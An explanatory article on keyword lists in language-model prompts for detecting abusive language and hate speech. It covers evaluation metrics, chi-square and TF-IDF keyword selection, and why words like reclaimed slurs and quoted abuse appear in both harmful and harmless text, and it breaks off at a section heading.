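# Keyword lists in prompts for detecting abusive language: when they help and when they mislead

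## What is a keyword list in a prompt, and how does it differ from a keyword filter?

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Much of it concerns abusive language, which is insulting or demeaning. Two related categories are hate speech, which attacks people because of a group identity such as religion, race or gender, and profanity, which is swearing, whether or not it is aimed at anyone. Large platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so software makes most of the first decisions.

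Some of that software now consists of language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce an answer to a written request, called a prompt. A language-model classifier is a language model prompted to assign a text to one of several categories. Some developers also include a keyword list in the prompt, giving words typical of each category as a hint. A keyword filter is an older and much simpler program that flags every text containing a listed word, regardless of the rest of the text. The list and the filter can lead to different verdicts on the same post even when they contain the same words.

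### The parts of a classifier prompt

At a minimum, the prompt needs the category names and the text to judge. Names alone are ambiguous, because people who study or police hate speech do not agree on what it is. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) sets out the definitions behind four English hate-speech datasets. One covers hostile language aimed at someone because of actual or perceived innate characteristics. Another excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. A post that attacks men for being men could therefore count as hate in the first dataset but not in the second, and the words "hate speech" alone do not specify which definition applies. Most prompts therefore add a definition of each category.

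Many prompts also include a few texts labeled with the correct answers, a technique known as few-shot prompting. These examples show the model what counts as abusive in practice. They don't retrain the model, so they affect its answers only while they are in the prompt.

The keyword list usually comes after the definitions and examples and before the text to judge. An invented prompt with two harmful categories and five words for each might read:

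> Assign the comment at the end to one category: abusive, religious hate, or none.
>
> Abusive: the comment insults or demeans someone. Religious hate: the comment attacks people because of their religion.
>
> Examples: "You're a waste of everyone's time" is abusive. "People of that faith shouldn't be allowed to teach" is religious hate. "Is the bakery open on Sunday?" is none.
>
> Words often found in abusive comments: liar, thief, mad, shame, worthless. Words often found in religious hate: Muslim, Hindu, mosque, infidel, priest. These words are hints and do not settle the matter.
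>
> Comment: …

Hossan and Roy Dipta (2025), in *PromptGuard at BLP-2025 Task 1*, used a prompt much like this in a competition to sort Bengali texts into six categories: none, sexism, abusive, profane, religious hate and political hate. The dataset thus treats "abusive" as separate from profanity and the kinds of hate. Their prompt opens with the task and the category names, gives 20 labelled examples per category, and then lists common words for the categories between a pair of tags. The list for "abusive" has nine entries, including the Bengali words for "thief", "mad", "shame", "shoe" and "TV". Above the lists, they wrote that a listed word "doesn't guarantee classification into that category" but can be a helpful indicator. Their system sends each text to the model three times, with different examples each time, and takes the majority answer, adding more rounds if there is no majority.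 The model was Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025 that is small by the standards of late 2026.

A language model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. A developer can let the model write out its answer, or can compare the probabilities of the permitted answers and take the highest. SemIf, one of the systems that Paschalides and colleagues tested, does the second with an unmodified model. Neither method includes a separate step that looks up the comment's words in the keyword list. The model processes the list as text, just as it does the definitions and examples, so the list affects the answer only by changing those probabilities.

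### The same words in a filter

Suppose two comments arrive:

> "You're a liar and nobody wants you here."
>
> "The film is about a liar who learns to tell the truth."

The first comment insults someone and the second describes a plot. A keyword filter with "liar" on its list flags both, and if the operator removes the word, the filter passes both. It can't separate them because it checks only which listed words a text contains, and both comments contain the same ones. The filter will also pass "Do everyone a favour and never come back", which contains none of the ten words in the invented prompt.

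The classifier can also use the rest of the sentence. In the first comment, "You're a" and "nobody wants you here" also point to an insult. In the second, "the film is about" points away from one, so the model can set the hint aside and answer "none", as the last line of the list invites it to do. But a listed word may still pull the model toward "abusive" when the sentence is plainly harmless, and experiments are needed to measure how often that happens. In principle, a filter treats a listed word as sufficient to flag a comment, while the classifier treats it as evidence that it may weigh or ignore.

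A second weakness of filters is that the simplest kind looks for a string of letters anywhere in the text, including inside longer words. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes this fault in its own detector. The researchers were studying ways to keep a chatbot safe after someone deliberately trains it on harmful material. They measured how harmful its replies had become partly with a list of 31 keywords, including "kill", "harm", "drug", "address", "illegal" and "fake". Each different keyword found in a reply added ten points, up to a maximum of 100. Because the program ignored word boundaries, "harm" matched "harmless", "address" matched "addressed" and "drug" matched "drugstore".

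A polite refusal, in which the chatbot said it could not address the request because the information would be harmful and illegal, scored 30. Dangerous instructions that used none of the 31 words would score 0. After the harmful training, a chatbot protected by the method under study refused 20% of the test requests, down from 100%, yet its keyword score fell from 24 to 20, which would wrongly indicate that it had become slightly safer. Akram and colleagues explain that compliant answers had replaced refusals, which had contained many of the keywords. They used a different measure of content safety for their main conclusions. Their experiment was very small (ten requests, an old 7-billion-parameter model, one run per setting), but the fault in the detector does not depend on sample size, since anyone can check the matching rule by hand.

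Matching only whole words would fix part of this, because "harm" would no longer match "harmless" or "harmful". But the polite refusal would still score 20, above the dangerous reply, because it contains "address" and "illegal" as whole words. Better matching also doesn't help when a word is used harmlessly, as "liar" is in the film comment.

Trained hate-speech classifiers can have the same problem as keyword filters. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) cites earlier research in which these classifiers learned to associate toxicity with names of groups, features of African American English and reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use with pride or affection), and relied too heavily on the presence of the term. A system that reads the whole sentence can therefore still behave somewhat like a filter. The practical question for a language-model classifier with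 a keyword list is how much it behaves this way.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless text that the system flags as harmful, such as the film comment that the filter flagged. A false negative is a harmful text that the system fails to flag. The table shows invented results for a classifier that labeled 1,000 comments, 100 of them abusive.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
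| Abusive | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 (false positives) | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are in fact harmful, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. A system that flags texts more readily tends to catch more abuse but also flag more harmless comments, so adding a keyword list can raise recall while lowering precision.

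F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 for the table is 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a system can't get a good score by doing well on only one. If the classifier flagged all 1,000 comments, its recall would be 1.0 and its precision 0.10. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

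Micro-F1 combines results across several categories by adding up the counts for all of them before applying the formula. When every text gets exactly one label, each mistake is a false positive for the category the system chose and a false negative for the category it should have chosen. Total false positives therefore equal total false negatives, so precision, recall and micro-F1 all equal accuracy, the share of texts labelled correctly. In the table, counting "harmless" as a category, micro-F1 is 940 of 1,000, or 0.94.

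That figure makes the classifier look better than it is. A program that called every comment harmless would score 0.90 while catching no abusive ones. Hossan and Roy Dipta report that in the Bengali competition, which used micro-F1, a program that gave every text the most common label scored 57.60 out of 100. Macro-F1 avoids this problem by calculating F1 for each category and taking the plain average, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The macro-F1 for the table is 0.85.

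Whether false positives or missed abuse matter more depends on how the model is used. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways Google could use a language model alongside its human reviewers. A model that clears harmless posts from the queue before people see them needs high recall, because nobody will check the posts it wrongly clears. A model that sends urgent cases straight to removal needs high precision. In a live queue covering more than 20 policies, a single prompt reached 95.1% recall while deciding 41.5% of the cases automatically. A keyword list that produces many false positives would do limited damage when the model only clears harmless posts, since a person looks at the flagged ones anyway, but much more when the model sends posts straight to removal.

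### From fixed scorers to written policies

Keyword lists in prompts matter more now than they did a few years ago because platforms increasingly put their moderation rules in the prompt. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) traces moderation from searches for particular slurs and insults, through classifiers trained on thousands of hand-labelled examples, to language models that can read a platform's policy. The trained classifiers are not given that policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they have to infer it from examples people labelled under it, and that they have to be retrained when the policy changes.

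Google's Jigsaw unit is closing Perspective API, the best-known of the trained systems, which scores comments for toxicity and related qualities. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says the service will run until December 31, 2026, gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for closing it, and offers users no direct help with moving elsewhere. Chance and Chang see the closure as part of a broader shift toward language models that interpret a policy written in ordinary language.

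*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) discusses this approach under the name "policy-as-prompt". A platform can change its moderation by editing a sentence instead of retraining a model. Adding a keyword is just as easy, which helps when new slang appears but also means that a bad keyword can go live in minutes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download, works this way. It takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies in prompt form, on subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

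The largest platforms have started moving to language models for content moderation but have not finished. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years, once they consistently outperform its current methods. It said these systems could adapt to fast-changing code words and slang. By October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) described Meta and other companies as moving toward language models for this work. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had early, confidential access to Meta's system. But Neumann and colleagues wrote in July that such models were not yet widely deployed on their own because of cost, bias and weaker performance outside English.

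For now, many systems combine small classifiers with large models. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a reasoning model to examine more closely, and acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model working directly from the policy. Kath and colleagues likewise describe large models as specialized tools for grey areas, such as sarcasm, that cheaper systems handle badly. Cost may not hold back the shift for long. On one set of test cases, Paschalides and colleagues found that a model built to choose among fixed answers scored within 1.6 macro-F1 points of the best commercial language model, at about 97% lower cost.

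Their other main result is that supplying a dataset's own definition and label descriptions changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts, but significantly improved agreement with the human labels in only 29% of the comparisons and worsened it in just as many. A keyword list is a similar kind of guidance, and it can also change many verdicts without making them more accurate.

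## How are the keywords chosen, and what does a strong statistical link to abuse show?

Developers take keywords from labelled comments, published dictionaries of offensive terms, or their own knowledge. With labelled comments, a program can score every word by how closely it is associated with abuse, but a word can score very highly even though most of the comments containing it are not abusive.

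### Data, dictionaries and judgement

Statistical selection starts with comments that people have sorted into categories. A program counts how often each word occurs in each category, turns the counts into a score, and keeps the words with the highest scores. This method can find local slang and odd spellings that a developer might not think of, but it also picks up quirks of the particular comments it is given.

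Choosing keywords from a dictionary of offensive terms requires no labelled comments. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on how hateful vocabulary changes over time, lists several widely used dictionaries, including the multilingual HurtLex and the crowdsourced Hatebase. Some dictionaries also record what each word can mean, but not how often people on a particular platform use it harmlessly. *HALTT* cites 2017 work by Davidson and colleagues in which keyword matching on social media had false-positive rates as high as 76% when used to distinguish hate speech from merely offensive language.

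A developer can also write the list by hand, perhaps from posts that moderators have recently seen. This involves no counting, so nobody knows how many harmless posts contain each listed word.

Some teams combine scoring with human review. *EGS* (2026) describes a safety system for educational chatbots. Its developers ranked phrases by a risk score and tested lists of the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, of which the top 5% gave the best F1. Experts then removed noisy terms and added dangerous expressions that the scores had missed, producing a final list of 350 entries. Phrases such as "commit crimes", "hate speech" and "having sex" can get high risk scores, but students also use them in ordinary questions about law, civics and health. The developers removed such phrases or gave them less weight.

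Hossan and Roy Dipta also chose keywords in two steps for PromptGuard, their Bengali classifier. They scored words with the chi-square statistic, then filtered them by hand for "cultural sensitivity" without recording which words they dropped. The final lists therefore depend partly on judgement.

### How chi-square scores a word

The chi-square statistic measures how far a set of counts departs from what we would expect if two things were unrelated. Here the two things are whether a comment contains the word and whether it is abusive.

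Annotators labelled 8,212 of the 35,522 comments in the Bengali competition's training data as abusive, according to Hasan, Alam and colleagues (2025) in *LLM-Based Multi-Task Bangla Hate Speech Detection*. Suppose a word occurs in 6% of the abusive comments and 2% of the rest.

| | Contains the word | Lacks the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 493 | 7,719 | 8,212 |
| Not abusive | 546 | 26,764 | 27,310 |
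| Total | 1,039 | 34,483 | 35,522 |

If the word had nothing to do with abuse, it would occur at the same rate in both rows. The expected count for any cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of comments. For abusive comments with the word, that is 8,212 × 1,039 / 35,522, or 240.2. Chi-square compares each observed count O with its expected count E and adds up the results:

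χ² = sum over the four cells of (O − E)² / E

| Cell | Observed | Expected | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive, with the word | 493 | 240.2 | 266.1 |
| Not abusive, with the word | 546 | 798.8 | 80.0 |
| Abusive, without the word | 7,719 | 7,971.8 | 8.0 |
| Not abusive, without the word | 26,764 | 26,511.2 | 2.4 |

Each observed count differs from its expected count by 252.8. Dividing by the expected count gives this difference the most weight where the fewest comments were expected, so abusive comments that contain the word contribute three quarters of the total score of about 357.

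Stanford NLP's textbook page *Chi2 Feature selection* gives 3.84 as the usual threshold for statistical significance in a table of this size. If the word and abuse were unrelated, chance would produce a higher value less than 5% of the time. A value of 357 is so far above the threshold that chance is not a plausible explanation.

Chi-square alone doesn't show how strong the link is, because it also grows with the amount of data. With a tenth of the comments and the same percentages, the score would be about 36. Dividing chi-square by the number of comments removes this effect and gives the square of the correlation between the word and the label. Here the result is 0.01, so the correlation is 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the link is weak even though it is certain.

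A chi-square score also doesn't show the direction of the link. Forman (2003) points out in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification* that the formula is symmetric, so a word can score highly because it is unusually rare in a category. If the invented word occurred in 2% of the abusive comments and 6% of the rest, it would still score about 210, even though it would then be a sign that a comment is not abusive. Anyone building a keyword list has to check the direction separately.

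Forman adds that the statistic behaves erratically when expected counts are very small, as they are for rare words and small categories. Running the test on thousands of words at once is also a problem, since some will pass by chance. Stanford NLP's *Assessing chi-square as a feature selection method* (2008) accepts the method for ranking words by usefulness, but not for claiming that particular words are truly linked to a category.

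### From a score to a probability

A moderator wants to know how likely a comment is to be abusive, given that it contains the word. The table answers this directly: 493 of 1,039, or 47%. Despite the score of 357, a comment with the word is slightly more likely not to be abusive. (Some of the other 546 may still be harmful, because "not abusive" in this dataset includes profanity and three kinds of hate.)

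Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where the 47% comes from. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of abuse, given the word = odds of abuse beforehand × (share of abusive comments with the word / share of other comments with the word)

Before the word is considered, the odds that a comment is abusive are 8,212 to 27,310, or 0.30 to 1. The word occurs in 6% of abusive comments and 2% of others, so its presence triples the odds to 0.90 to 1. This is a probability of 0.90 / 1.90, or 47%.

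The word triples the odds that a comment is abusive, but the starting odds depend on where the comments come from. Abusive comments make up 23% of this dataset. On a platform where the base rate (the share of all posts that are abusive) is 1%, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the word raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. In a batch of 10,000 posts, the word would appear in 6 of the 100 abusive posts and 198 of the 9,900 others. A filter that flagged every post containing the word would be wrong about 97% of the posts it flagged, even if people used the word as they did in the training data.

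A word like this can still be useful alongside other evidence. If the rest of a comment makes the probability of abuse about 50%, tripling the odds raises it to about 75%, provided the word adds evidence that the rest of the comment doesn't already contain. But a bare list of "words often found in abusive comments" doesn't include how strong the hint is or how common abuse is, and the model needs at least a rough idea of both.

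A high score is a weaker sign of a high probability when the category is rare. Stanford NLP gives a real example of the link between the word "export" and the topic of poultry in a collection of about 802,000 documents. The chi-square score is 284, which is overwhelming evidence of a link, yet only 49 of the 27,701 documents containing "export" (0.2%) are about poultry. The word makes the topic about seven times as likely, but the topic is so rare that it remains very unlikely.

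Sexism is the equivalent category in the Bengali data, with only 122 training comments. Hossan and Roy Dipta report a chi-square of 872 for the word for "woman" in that category. A hypothetical word that occurred in 400 comments, 36 of them sexist, would score about 886, even though 91% of the comments containing it were not sexist. The word for "woman" could therefore score 872 even if it is harmless nearly every time it is used.

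The ratio in Bayes' rule is one of the twelve scoring methods that Forman compared. It measures how much a word should shift the odds that a comment is abusive, which chi-square doesn't. Used alone, however, it can overrate rare words, because a word that occurs only once in the dataset, in an abusive comment, gets an infinite ratio. A careful developer would look at both the ratio and the number of comments it is based on.

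### TF-IDF gives nearly the same words

Another team in the competition chose its keywords with TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". Hasan, Musarrat and Adnan (2025), in *Ecstasy at BLP-2025 Task 1*, calculated two quantities for each word and multiplied them:

TF = times the word occurs in a comment / number of words in the comment

IDF = log(number of comments / number of comments containing the word)

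TF is higher when a word takes up more of a comment. IDF is close to zero for a word that occurs in almost every comment and rises as the word gets rarer. The team multiplied the two and averaged the result over all the comments in a category. For the invented word above, IDF is log(35,522 / 1,039), or 3.53 with natural logarithms. One occurrence in a ten-word comment gives 0.1 × 3.53, or about 0.35. If every comment had ten words, the average would be 0.021 for the abusive comments, 6% of which contain the word, and 0.007 for the others.

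Unlike chi-square, this score doesn't directly compare one category with the rest, so the same word can rank near the top in several. The team dropped any word that ranked among the top words in more than two categories. A word typical of both abusive and harmless comments can still stay on the list, because "none" counts as a category.

The two formulas select largely the same leading words. Hasan, Musarrat and Adnan print the top five words for each of the five harmful categories, and 22 of those 25 words also appear on PromptGuard's list for the same category. The other three are swear words that PromptGuard lists in a slightly different form. Both teams used the same competition data, so this overlap is not evidence that the words would work on another platform.

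The TF-IDF scores also show that the abusive category has little vocabulary of its own. Its top words average 0.008, compared with 0.023 for religious hate and 0.022 for sexism. That is only slightly above the 0.007 average for the top words in harmless comments, which include "brother", "very" and "price".

### Which comments produced PromptGuard's keywords?

Hossan and Roy Dipta built a balanced pool of 720 comments, 120 per category, and drew the examples in their prompts from it. They describe the keyword scoring next but don't say which comments they scored, so a reader could easily assume that the keywords came from the same pool.

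The published scores make that very unlikely. For a two-by-two table, chi-square divided by the number of comments is a squared correlation, which can't be greater than 1, so the highest possible score in a pool of 720 comments is 720. The paper prints eight scores, two for each category except "abusive" and "none", and they range from 802 to 2,980. The full training set of 35,522 comments is the obvious source.

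A score can exceed this limit if the software counts how many times a word occurs in each comment, as scikit-learn's *chi2* can, instead of only whether it occurs. But to reach 2,980 in the small pool this way, a swear word would have to occur about 600 times in the 120 profane comments and never in the other 600 comments. That would be an average of five times per profane comment, and more than half of the profane comments in the training data have ten words or fewer.

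Hossan and Roy Dipta present PromptGuard as a way to classify hate speech without a large labelled dataset, but the keywords seem to have required one. In a pool of 720 comments, a word that occurs in 1% of them would appear in about seven, or roughly one per category if it were unrelated to the labels. Forman calls chi-square erratic when expected counts are this small. A developer who copies the method with a few hundred labelled comments should expect a much less reliable list.

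### Topic words and attack words

PromptGuard's five lists have 58 entries between them. The table gives English equivalents, leaving out the coarsest swear words.

| Category | Entries | Words in English |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 9 | broker (also "stooge"), TV, worthless, thief, lie, mad, shoe, shame, amen |
| Profane | 13 | dog, pig, bastard, child, boy, brother-in-law (a common insult, in two spellings), point or instalment, and several stronger words |
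| Religious hate | 12 | Muslim (two words), Hindu, Jew, Islam, Allah, religion, religious, mosque, mullah, infidel, divine wrath |
| Political hate | 13 | vote, election, government, politics, party (two words), the people, Awami, League, BNP, Hasina, illegal, thief |
| Sexism | 11 | woman (two words), man (two words), girl, gender, marriage, extramarital affair, hijra (a South Asian third-gender community), hotel, residential |

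Some of these are attack words, such as "worthless", "bastard" and "infidel", which can insult someone by themselves. Many others are topic words, which only show what a comment is about. Nine of the twelve entries on the religious list just refer to a religion, its followers, its god or its place of worship. Eleven of the thirteen on the political list name parties, a politician or ordinary political matters. The sexism list has no plain insults, although some people use "hijra" as an insult.

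A topic word may contribute little to the attack in an abusive sentence. The annotation guidelines by Hasan, Alam and colleagues give an example of religious hate that reads, in translation, "All people in this religion are bad". The listed word is "religion", but the hostility comes from "all" and "bad". Their example of sexism, "Women should cook only", contains no word that is hostile on its own.

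A real comment on the competition's website, BLP Workshop's *Bangla Multi-task Hatespeech Identification Shared Task*, has the same pattern. The comment, which the annotators labelled political hate, translates roughly as "When will you catch the Awami League's terrorists? You don't have the courage." Its two listed words, "Awami" and "League", only name a political party and could equally appear in a report of the party's annual conference. The accusatory word, "terrorists", isn't on the list.

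A few entries probably reflect the source of the comments more than abuse. Hasan, Alam and colleagues collected them from YouTube, mainly from videos by Somoy TV, a Bangladeshi news channel. Their guidelines give, as an example of an attack on an organisation, a comment that the channel seems to belong to the government. "TV" may well be on the abusive list because viewers were insulting the broadcaster, in which case it would be useless on a cooking forum. "Hotel" and "residential" together form an ordinary Bengali term for a hotel with rooms, so comments on a few news stories could have put both on the sexism list. "Amen" is harder to explain. It might come from curses phrased as prayers, or it might be unusually rare in abusive comments, since chi-square gives high scores to those words too.

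"Thief" is on both the abusive and the political list, and examples in the guidelines support both placements. "All political leaders are thieves" is their example of political hate, while another example calls a named person a thief. The word suggests an attack but doesn't show which category the comment belongs to. Topic words such as "mosque" and "election" help the classifier choose between religious and political hate once the rest of the comment shows that it is an attack. This is useful in a competition with six categories, but much less useful to a platform that only needs to decide whether a post is harmful, because harmless posts about mosques and elections contain the same words.

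Chi-square favours topic words because it compares religious hate with all the other comments in the dataset. Most of those are about something else, so any word to do with religion stands out. Comparing hateful comments about religion with harmless comments about religion would remove much of this effect. If "mosque" were equally common in both groups, its score would fall to zero, and words that express hostility would move up the ranking. Finding enough comments would be difficult, though. The training set has only 676 examples of religious hate and 122 of sexism, so many of the expected counts would again be very small.

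## Why do the same words appear in abusive and harmless writing?

Semantic overlap is the use of the same word in both abusive and harmless texts. Topic words such as "mosque" are one source, and there are at least five others. These sources differ in the information a classifier needs to interpret the word correctly. Often the rest of the sentence is enough, but other cases depend on earlier messages or on facts about the speaker and the target that may not appear in the text. The examples in this table are invented.

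| Source of overlap | Abusive | Harmless | What usually settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | "Look at that *aderfi*" (Greek slur for a gay man) | "My *aderfi* lives in Patras" (sister) | Rest of the sentence |
| Ordinary word aimed at someone | "You're mad, go away" | "I'm mad about cricket" | Rest of the sentence |
| Swearing | "You fucking idiot" | "The fucking train is late again" | Rest of the sentence |
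| Mention of abuse | "Women are liars" | "He told my class that women are liars" | Rest of the sentence or the conversation |
| Reclaimed slur | "A queer like you wouldn't understand" | "At last, another queer in the office!" | Who is speaking, and to whom |
| Name of a group or topic | "Muslims ruin every town" | "Muslims in our town are fasting" | Rest of the sentence |

### When the sentence is enough

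The surrounding words usually show which of its two meanings *aderfi* has, and the same is true of the Bengali word for "brother-in-law" on PromptGuard's list. A comment consisting only of such a word is harder to interpret, because the model would need the post that the comment answers.

"Thief" and "mad" become insults when someone applies them to a person, so the classifier has to identify whom the word describes. The sentence usually shows this, but it may not show whether the description is fair. "The minister is a thief" could be abuse or a blunt summary of a court verdict, and telling which requires facts about the minister.

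Whether swearing is abusive depends on what the swear word is attached to. HateCheck, a set of short test sentences from 2021, contains both "What is it with you fucking women?" and "That's a great fucking idea." *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that four systems of that period classified the harmless swearing almost perfectly, but got only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs right. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which contains plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

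The name of a group doesn't show the speaker's attitude, but the sentence around it usually does. *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection* (Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand, 2025) used 2,221 sentences from Twitter about Muslims, Jews, women or gay people, without any surrounding conversation. Of these, 1,249 were abusive. One abusive example is "Muslims terrorize the world daily". By contrast, "Muslims pillage embassy of Saudi Muslims" also describes violence but reports a single event.

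The researchers turned this difference into a rule. A sentence counts as abusive if it describes a habit instead of one event, and also shows the group either as wrongdoers or as people who reject what others value. GPT-4, a 2023 model, answered the questions about habit, wrongdoing and values, and the rule used those answers to classify the sentence. The rule reached a macro-F1 of 86.2 out of 100. Combining the answers with the model's direct judgements of the sentence raised the best score to 86.9, against 81.8 for a single human annotator. The human score is easy to beat because it compares one randomly chosen person with the majority view of five. The sentences are also shorter and cleaner than most real posts. But the results suggest that a word like "Muslims" needn't mislead a model that considers what the sentence claims about the group.

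### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while a remark that "bananas" has seven letters only mentions it. People who report or challenge abuse often have to mention abusive language.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether classifiers can distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it. They paired hateful or false statements with replies that challenge them, known as counterspeech. In one pair, the statement is "Jews are born greedy" and the reply explains that this charge comes from medieval stereotypes. Replies tend to repeat the language they object to. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by the statement and the reply averaged 3.4 words, so a keyword filter would often flag both.

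The table shows how often each system flagged counterspeech as hate speech, and how much of the real hate speech it missed.

| System | Counterspeech flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective API (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

All of these models are old and the hate-speech test was small, so the exact ranking matters less than the pattern. When asked directly whether hateful language was being used or mentioned, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies. Across hate speech and misinformation together, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it made this mistake, compared with 4.5% of those where it correctly identified the mention.

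GPT-4's flagging rate also varied with the group under discussion. It flagged 12.2% of the replies defending Jewish people and 9.1% of those defending people of colour, but 1.2% of those defending women and 0.8% of those defending migrants. In the misinformation test, it wrongly flagged 25% of the replies that contained quotation marks, which ought to signal a mention, and 9.8% of the rest. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote word for word when the original is especially severe. If so, some of the most careful replies would contain the worst words.

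Changing the prompt can reduce these errors. When the researchers explained the distinction, gave examples and asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, it flagged 1.6% of the counterspeech instead of 8.9%. It still caught 77.6% of the hate speech, down from 80.0%.

Some mentions make sense only within a conversation. One reply in the data begins "What do you mean by being forced fed?" It answers a complaint about schools teaching Islam, but a moderator who saw only the reply couldn't know that. Gligorić and colleagues also acknowledge that people can disguise an attack as a mention. Someone who writes "I'm only repeating what everyone says about them" may well be endorsing it.

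### Reclaimed words and the identity of the speaker

Even a complete sentence containing a reclaimed slur can be harmless from one person and abusive from another. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024). "Gender-queer" here covers transgender and non-binary people, and anyone else whose gender falls outside social norms.

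The researchers selected 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each tweet used a slur in a way that might be harmless, but Detoxify, an older toxicity classifier, had scored it as highly toxic. The researchers then made eight versions of each tweet, each with a different slur for LGBTQ+ people. Six gender-queer annotators judged these versions, with two judging each text. They judged it once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming that the author didn't.

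They judged 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author was a member of the group and 82.4% harmful if the author was an outsider. They were less likely to judge an outsider's text harmful if it quoted a slur, discussed it or objected to someone else's use of it. They were more likely to judge a group member's text harmful if it applied the slur to other people.

The study tested Detoxify, Perspective API and three language models that are small or old by current standards: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. When the writer was a group member, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful texts, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful. With a plain prompt, the best F1 of any language model was 0.36 for group members and 0.72 for outsiders, so the models did better with outsiders, which is how they seemed to treat writers by default. Stating in the prompt that the writer was a group member raised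 the best F1 for group members only to 0.39. Four worked examples with explanations raised it to 0.53.

In 464 of the texts, the wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group, for instance by saying "some of us". These should have been easier, yet no model reached an F1 above 0.24 under any prompt. This is partly because so few of them were harmful (only about 15, judging by the published recall figures), which makes high precision difficult for any classifier. But the low base rate doesn't fully explain the scores, since GPT-3.5's figures with the plain prompt imply that it flagged more than half of the harmless texts among the 464.

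The models' scores also depended far more than people's judgements on which of the eight slurs a text contained. The slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements, but at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores with the plain prompt. The share for the models fell as the researchers added information about the author and worked examples.

The researchers chose tweets that a classifier had already scored as toxic, so the study can't show how often ordinary posts by gender-queer people get flagged. It does show that some texts don't contain enough information to classify them correctly. The missing information is about the author, so a keyword list can't supply it. Chance and Chang's 2026 audit of reclaimed slurs found that newer systems still have trouble with them.

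### Does abuse depend on intent?

*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that words are never quite enough to identify abuse, because abuse depends on what the speaker meant to do. According to the paper, most platform rules and legal definitions refer to someone's state of mind, usually the speaker's. A classifier receives only the words, and different states of mind can produce the same words. The paper's example is a joking threat to kill someone for leaving the dishes again, which the older classifier ToxicBERT flags as toxic and threatening.

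In 2024, Instagram allowed people to share hate speech in order to challenge it or raise awareness, and asked them to make that purpose clear. But the people who label training data often have little information for judging purpose. Of the 42 papers on abuse datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 20 mentioned intent in the labelling instructions, and 15 gave annotators context such as the conversation or account details. Only three did both and asked annotators to identify the target.

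The argument is weakest where it claims that intent decides whether a post is hate speech. TikTok's definition covers content that "intends to or does attack" a protected group, so a post can qualify even if its writer didn't intend an attack. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines hate speech by its role in denying people equal opportunities and rights. On that view, someone who repeats a degrading stereotype has produced hate speech even if they sincerely believe it is a helpful fact. Wang and colleagues accept that some approaches put harm first, and say they are examining what follows when a platform's own rules rely on intent.

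Words can still reveal intent, and much of the evidence moderators use to judge it is text. Jaremko and colleagues' classifier had no access to anyone's state of mind, yet it agreed with the majority of annotators more closely than a single person did. Instagram's rule also depends on intent that other people can read in the post.

The argument is therefore strongest when the evidence lies outside the message, as with reclaimed slurs and rough jokes between friends. Even then, a classifier may need information about the conversation or the relationship between the two people more than a theory of what the speaker was thinking. A developer can put earlier messages in the prompt, but adding personal details about the author raises privacy problems and may still not show whether the message is abusive.

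### How older classifiers learned to rely on keywords

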